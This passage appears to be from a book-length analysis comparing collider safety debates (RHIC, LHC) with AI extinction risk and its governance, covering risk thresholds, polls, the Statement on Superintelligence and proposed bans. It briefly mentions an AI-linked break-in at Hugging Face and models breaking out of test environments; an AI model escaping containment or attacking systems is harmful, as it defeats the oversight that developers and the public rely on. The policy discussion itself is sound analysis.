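In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent asked whether the limits on the risk would be low enough even if they were right. Multiplying a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of catastrophe by six billion people gives 120 expected deaths. De Rújula, who led CERN's own panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the two numbers.

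Kent used two principles from risk analysis to defend multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. One is that people are risk averse, so they dislike a gamble at least as much as a certain loss equal to the gamble's average loss. The other is that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thought no government would have approved RHIC if everyone had known it would kill exactly 120 members of the public, say through a radiation leak. He guessed that most people would draw the line somewhere below about ten deaths.

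By this reasoning, a risk is negligible only if it is well below one in six billion, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the first limit in the table is below that threshold, and Kent thought even its expected toll of 0.12 deaths was not obviously negligible.

The 120 deaths are the most that the supernova argument allows, and nobody expected them. Kent wrote that if current theory is correct, the true risk is zero. But a laboratory that relies on a limit alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high. Otherwise it needs another argument. The panel had one, the theoretical case against strangelets, which it considered sufficient, but the public reassurance had relied heavily on cosmic rays. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?*, the director, John Marburger, says that nature has been making comparable collisions for billions of years with no sign of disaster.

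Kent next looked for a limit that people already accepted. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year. The people most exposed to such a site usually number between a few and a few hundred, and Kent took a typical accident to kill about five. The rest is arithmetic:

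5 deaths × 10⁻⁶ a year = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year

5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 6 × 10⁹ people ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

A society that treated extinction as it treats nuclear waste would want the yearly risk far below 10⁻¹⁵. The supernova limit is about two million times that figure.

That limit counts only people alive now. Kent also supposed that humanity might last another billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time, each living a hundred years. That comes to 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times as many as are alive at once, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year. The radiation board's guidelines partly support this, since they say that people at any time in the future should get at least as much protection as people today. Kent admitted that counting future lives was controversial, because it isn't clear who bears the loss when people never come to exist.

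The step to 10⁻¹⁵ can also be challenged. The board set its limit to protect each exposed person. If an experiment had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, each person would face the same risk as someone living near the waste site. Kent's much stricter figure follows only if the limit should tighten as the number of possible victims grows. Most people would probably agree that it should tighten somewhat, but the board's rule doesn't establish that it should do so in exact proportion.

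### Compton's three in a million

Kent found one earlier case in which a scientist had reportedly set a limit beforehand. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, who had headed a Manhattan Project laboratory, for the magazine *American Weekly*. By her account, he had decided not to go ahead with the first atomic bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly lower.

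Kent could not see how any calculation could have produced Compton's figure. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller had studied whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but they gave no numerical probability in their report. They mentioned only a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, and recommended more work. In April 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who replied through a colleague that the analysis was definitive, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

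Bethe denied that the risk was ever that high, which leaves open whether Compton used the number. Kent thought Compton had, because Compton seems never to have corrected an article that made him look reckless. If so, Compton was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, given the world's population in 1945, in a war that was killing millions of people a year. The supernova limit for RHIC is 150 times lower, but RHIC had no wartime purpose to weigh against the risk. *American Weekly*'s readers don't appear to have objected to Compton's figure.

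### Asteroids and benefits

People at CERN and Brookhaven had a different standard in mind, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from asteroids. A stricter version requires it to be very much smaller. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive, the natural risk is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year.

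The supernova limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year passes the test at the upper end of the range but fails it at the lower end. The panel's weakest lunar limit, 10⁻⁶ a year, is at least a hundred times too high to pass.

Kent's main objection was that one risk doesn't justify adding another that people could avoid. Nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not defend itself by saying that the extra deaths barely changed the totals. He also noted that engineers were already considering ways to deflect asteroids. Still, many thoughtful people he spoke to found the test reasonable, and he did not claim to have refuted it. Although the test doesn't justify creating a smaller risk, it has some value in setting priorities, because it would be odd for a society that spends little on the larger risk to spend a fortune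 on the smaller one.

The best objection to Kent is that he counts an experiment's risks and leaves out its benefits. He replied that his example of 120 certain deaths already allows for benefits, because people would reject RHIC on those terms even though they value physics. But he agreed that the 10⁻¹⁵ limit might be too strict once benefits count, since an experiment in basic science could have a small chance, perhaps much larger than 10⁻¹⁵, of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. Anyone who makes this case has to acknowledge that there is a risk and argue that it is worth taking, which Kent said RHIC's defenders had not done.

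Putting a price on the risk is difficult. The Harvard Crimson's *Safe at Any Speed* discusses an attempt by Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote a book about catastrophes. Harvard physicists rejected his calculation, and the Crimson took this to suggest that the danger might be small enough for most people to tolerate. The physicists may have been right about strangelets, but their view of the probability isn't evidence of how much risk the public would accept.

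### When the safety argument may be wrong

Kent asked whether a reported risk was low enough. A few years later, Ord and colleagues asked whether anyone should believe the reported figure in the first place. In their formula, X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report might put the risk of disaster at one in a billion and have a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds about one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's own estimate. If the disaster did happen, the report would probably have been flawed.

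The chance that such a report contains a serious mistake may be higher than one in a thousand. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large medical database, but one study estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 or 2 per cent of drug orders, even though they know that a patient's life may depend on it. Physicists are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were thousands of times better.

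They then applied the formula to the LHC. If the collider destroyed the Earth, 6.5 billion people would die, and if society would tolerate at most *l* expected deaths, the second term of the formula must satisfy

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*

Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. The chance of disaster given such a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without an argument for it, and found no plausible set of numbers that met the condition without further argument. They called more analysis "critical" and wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to do it, although they expected CERN to go ahead anyway. If society would tolerate only ten expected deaths, as Kent proposed, the figure would have to be below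 0.0015 per cent.

The weak point in this verdict is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues said that people have very little idea what this chance is, but they treated 0.15 per cent as suspiciously low, and it may be far too high. Even if the white-dwarf calculation were flawed, black holes would be dangerous only if space had extra dimensions of the right size, the black holes were stable against nearly all theoretical expectation, and they lost their charge. Multiplying the probabilities of those conditions could reasonably give a number well below one in a million. That number would also depend on an argument that might be wrong, so the disagreement remains, but the formula alone doesn't show that the LHC was too risky to run.

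They pointed out that their method also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take reports at face value. A reported risk of one in a billion still becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

For AI, the correction makes little difference to the most alarming estimates. Suppose an argument puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and has one chance in a thousand of being wrong. The corrected figure is then between 9.99 and 10.09 per cent, whatever the chance of extinction is if the argument is wrong. The formula was made for tiny probabilities, where even a small chance of error can matter far more than the original figure.

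No argument about AI is 99.9 per cent reliable. If there is an even chance that the reasoning behind the 10 per cent estimate is worthless, and the risk would be negligible in that case, the estimate falls to 5 per cent. Only near certainty that this reasoning is wrong would bring the estimate close to the limits set by Kent, Compton or the asteroid test.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is mistaken matters much more to people who think the danger is tiny. Someone might put the chance of extinction at one in a million because people can always switch a computer off. If there is one chance in ten that this reason is mistaken, and a 1 per cent chance of extinction if it is, the risk becomes about one in a thousand. The sceptic can reply that extinction would be very unlikely even if people couldn't switch the system off, since an AI would still have to defeat them. That is a fair reply,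 but it is a second argument that needs its own defence. CERN's physicists had published several arguments, and critics could check how far each depended on the others.

### What an uneventful run proves

The LHC ran until June 2026 without destroying anything, but its safe operation is weaker evidence that the risk was tiny than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) explain why in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Even if some process wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive would be in a region that had survived so far.

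It is contested whether survivors can learn anything about a risk from having survived it, but the answer hardly matters for the LHC. Suppose a person in 2008 thought it equally likely that the collider was safe and that it had a 50 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. By the ordinary rules of probability, surviving should lower their belief that it was dangerous from one half to one third. If survivors learn nothing from surviving, it stays at one half. If the chance of destruction were one in 50 million instead of 50 per cent, surviving would make almost no difference under either rule, just as a passenger can't tell from one safe landing whether the odds of a crash were one in a million or one in a billion. The LHC's uneventful run is evidence against predictions of near-certain doom, but it is almost no evidence about the small risks that Kent and Ord discussed. It also doesn't rule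 out a black hole that is growing too slowly to have caused any trouble yet.

Better evidence comes from things whose destruction would not have killed the observers. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, since astronomers would still detect its gravity if one had. Some planets around other stars are visibly intact, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. A search also avoids survivorship bias if it could have found something harmless, such as a positively charged strangelet. Physics Today's *Strangelets do not exist on the Moon* (2009) reports that an analysis of lunar soil found no strangelets, which undermined a possible sighting from a decade earlier.

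None of these checks works for vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive at almost the same moment as any sign of it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead relied on the Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They calculated with 99.9 per cent confidence that catastrophes must be more than 1.1 billion years apart on average. Using the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions pose at least a thousand times the risk of artificial ones, they put the accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

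In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that the Earth's age can't put a limit on the risk of most disasters, because an asteroid, for example, can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If planets face the same yearly risk whenever they form, a late planet is as likely as an early one to last the 4.6 billion years that observers need, so its late formation is no evidence about the risk. His objection is right for asteroids, strangelets and black holes. But it doesn't seem to apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not it had planets yet, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed the Earth's age only for that case in their longer paper.

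His second objection is stronger. On the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions, natural collisions pose only about ten times the risk of artificial ones, so the limit would be 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Even 10⁻¹² is a thousand times higher than the figure he derived from radiation policy.

### Whether tiny chances would forbid everything

Critics of this kind of arithmetic say that if a one in a trillion chance is too high, nobody could do anything, because it is impossible to prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, and the two expected losses cancel out.

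This works for pencils but is less help with colliders, where physicists have described mechanisms for disaster and a strict limit would be impossible to meet. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a safety argument is wrong. To stay below Kent's limit of 10⁻²² a year, the yearly chance of disaster if the argument is wrong would have to be less than 10⁻¹⁸, and no evidence could establish such a number. Together, Kent's strictest limit and Ord's formula would rule out any experiment for which someone can describe a coherent route to disaster. Leben proposed a threshold of plausibility to avoid this result, but he never said where the threshold lies.

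Kent expected the charge that his limits were "impossibly Utopian". He accepted that they might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, and said that people would have to think again if nobody could apply them consistently. But he wanted to see specific examples before giving them up. He offered RHIC as a counterexample, where he thought more theoretical work, and perhaps cautious early runs to test the new physics, could almost certainly have put much tighter bounds on the risk.

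That is the most useful part of his case, and it holds even if 10⁻²² is the wrong number. When the possible loss is enormous, precautions that reduce even a tiny risk are worthwhile if they take little money or effort. A few months of calculation before the switch-on would have been a small burden for RHIC. Abandoning the machine would have been a great loss, and at odds of 10⁻¹⁵ or less, nobody can say whether doing so would have saved or lost lives on average, because the unknown benefits of the research might be just as large.

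A 1 per cent chance of AI killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the expected toll can be worrying without relying on tiny probabilities. The potential benefits are also a much stronger argument for AI than they were for a collider. About 60 million people die every year, and someone who believes that advanced AI would soon cure most diseases, and who counts only people alive today, might accept a 1 per cent risk to avoid a long delay.

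Counting future people reverses that answer. With Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives, lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save 10¹⁴ lives on average. At today's death rate, about six billion people would die during a century's delay, even if AI could have prevented all of those deaths. Few people trust a calculation that depends so heavily on the next billion years, but the answer would be the same if humanity had only a few hundred thousand years left.

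## Who should decide: experts, governments or the public

Neither physics nor computer science can settle how many expected deaths are acceptable, or how much future people should count. In practice, CERN's management made those judgments for the LHC, overseen by a council of governments that had approved the machine years earlier. Private companies mostly make them for AI.

### How governments approved the collider

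CERN's Council approved the LHC on 16 December 1994. Each member state has one vote on the Council and sends up to two delegates, usually one from the government and one scientist. Germany and Britain held up the decision for months, until France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, agreed to pay more. No country held a referendum, and the Council never voted on whether the collider might destroy the Earth. In 2008 its Scientific Policy Committee endorsed the safety reports, and CERN's management went ahead.

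This was arguably public consent through representatives. Voters could remove the governments that sent the delegates, and two of those governments had held up the project when they objected to something. The US Congress went further in 1993, when it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine in Texas designed for collisions of 40 TeV, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. The decision shows that a legislature can stop a collider, although Congress was worried about the cost rather than black holes.

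The timing weakens this case. The delegates approved the LHC about seven years before physicists predicted that it might make black holes, so they can't have accepted that risk on anyone's behalf. By the time Giddings and Mangano published their calculation, CERN had almost finished the machine, and a government that wanted to stop it would have had to write off billions. Calogero had wanted safety reviews to finish before a laboratory reached that point.

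The Council also represented few of the people at risk. The feared black hole would have destroyed the whole Earth, but the Council's 20 member states had about 470 million inhabitants in 2008, roughly 7 per cent of the world's population. Only the citizens of Geneva ever voted directly on CERN. In June 1953 they agreed, by 16,539 votes to 7,332, to let the laboratory build there.

### Who decides about AI

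Governments had to approve the LHC before it could be built because they were paying for it. AI companies raise their own money, so they can keep building stronger systems until a government stops them, which the US government has mostly chosen not to do. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that a presidential order rules out mandatory licences for new models. In June 2026 the president set up a scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but companies take part voluntarily.

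This could also be called consent through representatives, since Americans elected the president who chose the policy. But the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of Donald Trump's handling of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

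In November 2026 voters gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll which found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in the choices of more than half of voters. But an election covers many issues at once, so the result doesn't show what those voters want done about superintelligence.

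Some of them did vote directly on the industry's data centres. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 local measures were on the ballot that month, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. The main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. These voters were in much the same position as the Genevans of 1953, who could decide whether to have a laboratory next door but not which experiments it would do.

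### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement is the clearest proposal so far for giving the public the kind of say Slouka wanted over the collider.

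The signatories come from across American politics and well beyond it. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists as a signatory Frank Wilczek, who served on Brookhaven's safety panel and told a court that the LHC was safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, calculated with Nick Bostrom that the risk from accelerators was "reassuringly small". Two people prove little about expert opinion, but they count against the claim that fear of AI comes from the same people as fear of the collider.

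Critics mostly attacked the Statement as unworkable. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy at the White House, argued that people would find any real version of the policy much less pleasant to sign. In his view, a ban in one country would only let someone else build superintelligence first, and a ban everywhere would require a global body with almost unlimited power. It also troubled him that the ban would last until superintelligence was safe, because he couldn't see how safety research could continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said "never". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called it a "Stop AI" letter.

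Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, collected the replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The blogger Scott Alexander thought people could agree on a goal first and work out the rules later. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball correctly answered that child labour laws are much easier to enforce. A factory inspector can see a child at a machine, but there is no agreed test for when a system becomes superintelligent or whether it is safe.

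Krishnan's objection is weaker, because the Statement covers only superintelligence, and he has said that he doesn't expect even human-level AI soon. If he is right, the ban would have nothing to stop for years. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice, the demand would work as a ban until someone knew how to meet it.

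### What the polls measured

Along with the Statement, the Future of Life Institute released *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It was the institute's own survey, and the headline results support the institute's campaign. According to Hardin, 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

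The institute's descriptions of these results vary. Hardin writes of scientific agreement, while the institute's poll page refers to systems "proven safe and controllable", a much harder condition to meet. Hardin also calls the status quo "unregulated development", and few people would choose an option described that way. Tegmark then restated the 5 per cent as 95 per cent of Americans who "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

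Later polls used different questions.

| Poll | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | superintelligence | 64% against development until it is safe and controllable; 5% for the status quo |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | powerful AI systems | 30% for stopping until their safety can be evaluated; 47% for slowing down |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | October 2026 | pace of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

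The two 64 per cent figures match by coincidence. AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI in general, and someone can think it is moving too fast without wanting to ban anything. Its results also suggest that the 5 per cent depended heavily on the wording. A year later, after the break-in at Hugging Face and a summer of warnings, 35 per cent of Americans still thought that AI was developing at about the right speed or too slowly.

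Quinnipiac's 30 per cent is the closest figure to support for an immediate halt, and it is less than half the institute's 64 per cent. The difference in subject probably explains much of the gap, since people may oppose superintelligence without wanting companies to stop work on every powerful system. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which is closer to the institute's result. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and also wanted to stay ahead of China.

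Poll results are most consistent on supervision. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development, and 9 per cent opposed. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same of competing with China.

These polls are all American. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK" and said that his institute had. But it had asked 2,000 people in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population.

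### Would the collider have passed?

Supporters of expert review can object that a rule like the Statement's would have let public fear stop a safe machine. A reader of Mowshowitz's post went further and asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, a question for which the collider is a good test case.

The LHC would have met the first condition in 2008, when physicists' professional bodies endorsed the safety case and very few scientists disagreed. It would probably have met it in 2003 too, although nobody had yet worked through the scenario of a stable, neutral black hole. So the condition isn't too strict for a machine like the LHC, and may be too lax, because experts can agree on a conclusion before anyone has checked the hardest part of the argument.

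The second condition is harder to judge, because the Statement doesn't define how strong the buy-in must be or who would measure it. In the New Zealand poll, only about 14 per cent of people were moderately to very worried about a black hole. If buy-in means that most people don't object, the LHC would have passed easily there. If it means that most people actively approve, the LHC might have failed, since nearly half of the New Zealanders had paid it little attention. Using the website votes that supposedly found majorities against the switch-on would have stopped the LHC, which is a good reason not to measure consent that way.

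A referendum campaign might also have spread the fear. Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, has voted on disputed science with mixed results. In 1998 two thirds of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms, after scientists had campaigned against it. In 2005 about 56 per cent voted for a five-year moratorium on growing modified crops, although most scientific bodies considered the approved crops as safe as ordinary ones. Parliament has kept extending the moratorium. A public vote can therefore lead to a decades-long ban on something that most experts think harmless. Voters would probably have approved the LHC, because it was more like the laboratory research they had protected in 1998, but its supporters couldn't have been sure.

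For AI, a test of public buy-in would measure much more than fear of extinction. Americans surveyed by AP-NORC rated protecting workers about as important as keeping AI under human control, and a Minnesota truck driver it interviewed was most afraid of losing his job. A safe AI system could therefore still fail the test. Some people will see that as a flaw in the test, but others may think that having a job at stake is also a reason to have a say.

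A company with a large advertising budget could also win public approval without making its product any safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers people there saying that they had to "sell the public on AGI", or an angry public might not let them build it. The two conditions therefore protect people only if both are required.

### What experts can and cannot decide

Supporters of giving the public a say argue that experts can estimate a risk but have no special authority on how much of it other people should bear. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent complained that theoretical physicists and administrators had developed the criteria for running RHIC without representatives of the public or professional risk managers. He thought it wrong that acceptable risk should depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory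 chose to consult. He wrote that policy on catastrophes should rest on the majority's view, even if it turned out to differ from his own.

Physicists could reply that this division of labour matters only if there is a risk to tolerate. If an experiment can't destroy the Earth, nobody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a vote would only measure how well people understood the physics. This reply works well for vacuum decay, where the cosmic-ray evidence is overwhelming. It was weaker for strangelets at RHIC in 1999, when the panel gave the public an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the risk and called it comfortable. The panel was deciding what risk was tolerable, and most people would have rejected its choice.

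The estimates for AI are so high that the argument over how much risk is tolerable can't be avoided. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several from people who build the technology, including Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20 per cent. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People also can't opt out of this risk the way they can refuse to board a plane. Musk and the others may be wrong about the number, but if they believe it, then by building the technology they are deciding that everyone else should bear the risk.

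This is why the collider is a poor argument against the Statement. The LHC met the Statement's first condition, but AI researchers are far from meeting it, since surveys show them deeply divided about the danger. Someone can believe that public fear should not have been allowed to stop the LHC and still believe that superintelligence should wait for the kind of agreement the LHC had.

### The costs of waiting

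A safety delay would have cost CERN some money, because staff have to be paid whether or not the beams are running. It would also have held up physicists, including doctoral students who needed data to finish their degrees. But physicists could have made the same discoveries a year later, because the Higgs boson would have been just as easy to produce. Casadio, Harms and Fabi published their answer to Plaga's scenario while engineers repaired the magnets after the helium accident, so the breakdown gave the critics part of the delay they had wanted.

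Delaying AI could lead to more deaths if the delay holds back cures. The number would depend on which kinds of AI people delay. The Statement would leave companies free to build AI for medicine, energy or education, so the only loss would be the extra good that a superintelligence would have done. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, similarly argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that much of the most impressive AI, such as the systems that predict the shapes of proteins or drive cars, has little to do with the large language models that OpenAI and Anthropic are scaling up.

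Newport doesn't believe those companies can build a superintelligence, but he wants governments to intervene because he thinks trying to build one makes the companies reckless. He compares the experiment that led to the Hugging Face attack to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one gets through without crashing. He may be wrong about superintelligence, and AI improved faster in 2026 than many sceptics expected, but his case for intervention doesn't depend on his being right about that.

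Rivals are a more serious problem. Nobody was racing CERN, because the Americans had cancelled their own large collider, so a pause in Geneva would have been a pause everywhere. Trump opposes slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. A little arithmetic shows when that objection works. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if one country builds a superintelligence, r′ the chance if its rival does, and q the chance that the rival builds one while the first country waits. Waiting makes catastrophe less likely only if

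q × r′ < r

Suppose r and r′ are both 10 per cent and the rival has an 80 per cent chance of going ahead. Waiting then lowers the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, a small gain for giving up the lead. If the rival is more careless and r′ is 15 per cent, waiting raises the risk to 12 per cent. But if an agreement cuts the rival's chance of going ahead to 20 per cent, waiting lowers the risk to 3 per cent, even with r′ at 15 per cent. The formula leaves out what people might learn while they wait, which favours waiting, and what a rival might do with a superintelligence it controls, which favours going ahead.

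The answer depends mostly on whether rivals would agree to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban, compares the task to nuclear arms control and says that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union because he had to. It would be harder for inspectors to check what a data centre is training than it was to count missiles. But the largest training runs need enormous numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make, so governments could control the chips.

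The US government hasn't always put the race with China first. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the type of chip most at issue.

### The proposed ban and the voluntary accord

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It goes further than the Statement because its ban is permanent, and only another act of Congress could lift it, regardless of scientific agreement or public support. According to The Standard, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary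 with a lower threshold, covering systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

The bill would also halt work on existing kinds of AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that outside estimates suggest OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed in 2023. Companies couldn't train or adjust such systems during the pause, and afterward they would need federal approval to deploy them. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company. This part of the bill would stop much of the industry at once, so the argument that a ban does no harm if superintelligence is far away doesn't apply to it.

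As of early December 2026, both versions of the bill were in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. The new Democratic majorities will help, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants it at the top of the party's agenda. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat supported the ban.

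The one-page White House accord of 29 September takes the opposite approach. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't say who the auditors will be or what they must test. Companies are to check their own models and have an internal team review those checks before the outside auditor and the board committee get involved.

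The accord now has some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also have met by then. A government task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI in early February. The public will know if a company misses a deadline, but nobody can make it comply.

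### Remedies short of a vote

Kent proposed a middle course between leaving the decision to the laboratory and asking everyone. People would agree on an acceptable level of risk before any particular experiment was proposed, serious research on whether the experiment met it would start well in advance, and experts with no stake in the outcome would join the debate. His model was the regulation of nuclear waste. The British guidelines he cited held every applicant to the same target risk of one in a million a year and the same ceiling of one in 100,000, which a waste site may never exceed.

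He would have had trouble finding enough experts with no stake. Kent himself thanks CERN for financial support in the same paper that criticises the head of CERN's panel. The funding evidently didn't stop him from publishing that criticism, so a reviewer's freedom to publish may matter more than having no ties.

Risk limits agreed in advance are harder to apply to AI, because nobody can calculate whether a system meets a limit of one in a million, let alone one in 10¹⁵. A government could still set limits on observable events. For example, it could require a company to stop training whenever one of its models breaks out of a test environment, and to resume only when outside reviewers accept the explanation. This wouldn't establish the probability of extinction, but it would prevent the company from deciding afterwards that the incident was tolerable.

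Somebody has to appoint those reviewers and act on what they find. Under the accord, the company hires its own auditor and its own board reads the report. A reviewer who answers to a legislature could report problems to people with the power to stop the work. Several proposals in Washington move toward government oversight. Sanders's bill would give the new department a board of expert advisers. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill to require audits of AI systems that help to build new ones. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

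Such a system would have its own problems. Mondaq notes that the companies understand their models better than any official does, so the reviewers would depend on the companies for information. Politicians also compete over who is in charge. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders have been lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority.

The public may already prefer this kind of arrangement. The institute's poll found that Americans wanted AI regulated like medicines rather than by the industry itself. Elected politicians set the standards for new drugs and give a regulator the power to refuse them, and specialists then judge each application without a public vote. In a fuller analysis of the poll, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced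 AI, although half expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards.

CERN could easily have had something similar. In June 2008 the Council could have voted on its committee's safety report, which would have made each government answerable at home for accepting whatever risk remained. In 2003 a stricter regulator might have sent the physicists back to work out what a stable, neutral black hole would do, and it would very probably have approved the machine in 2008, before the first beam. The same regulator would have to refuse an application to build a superintelligence today, because it would have no comparable calculation to check.
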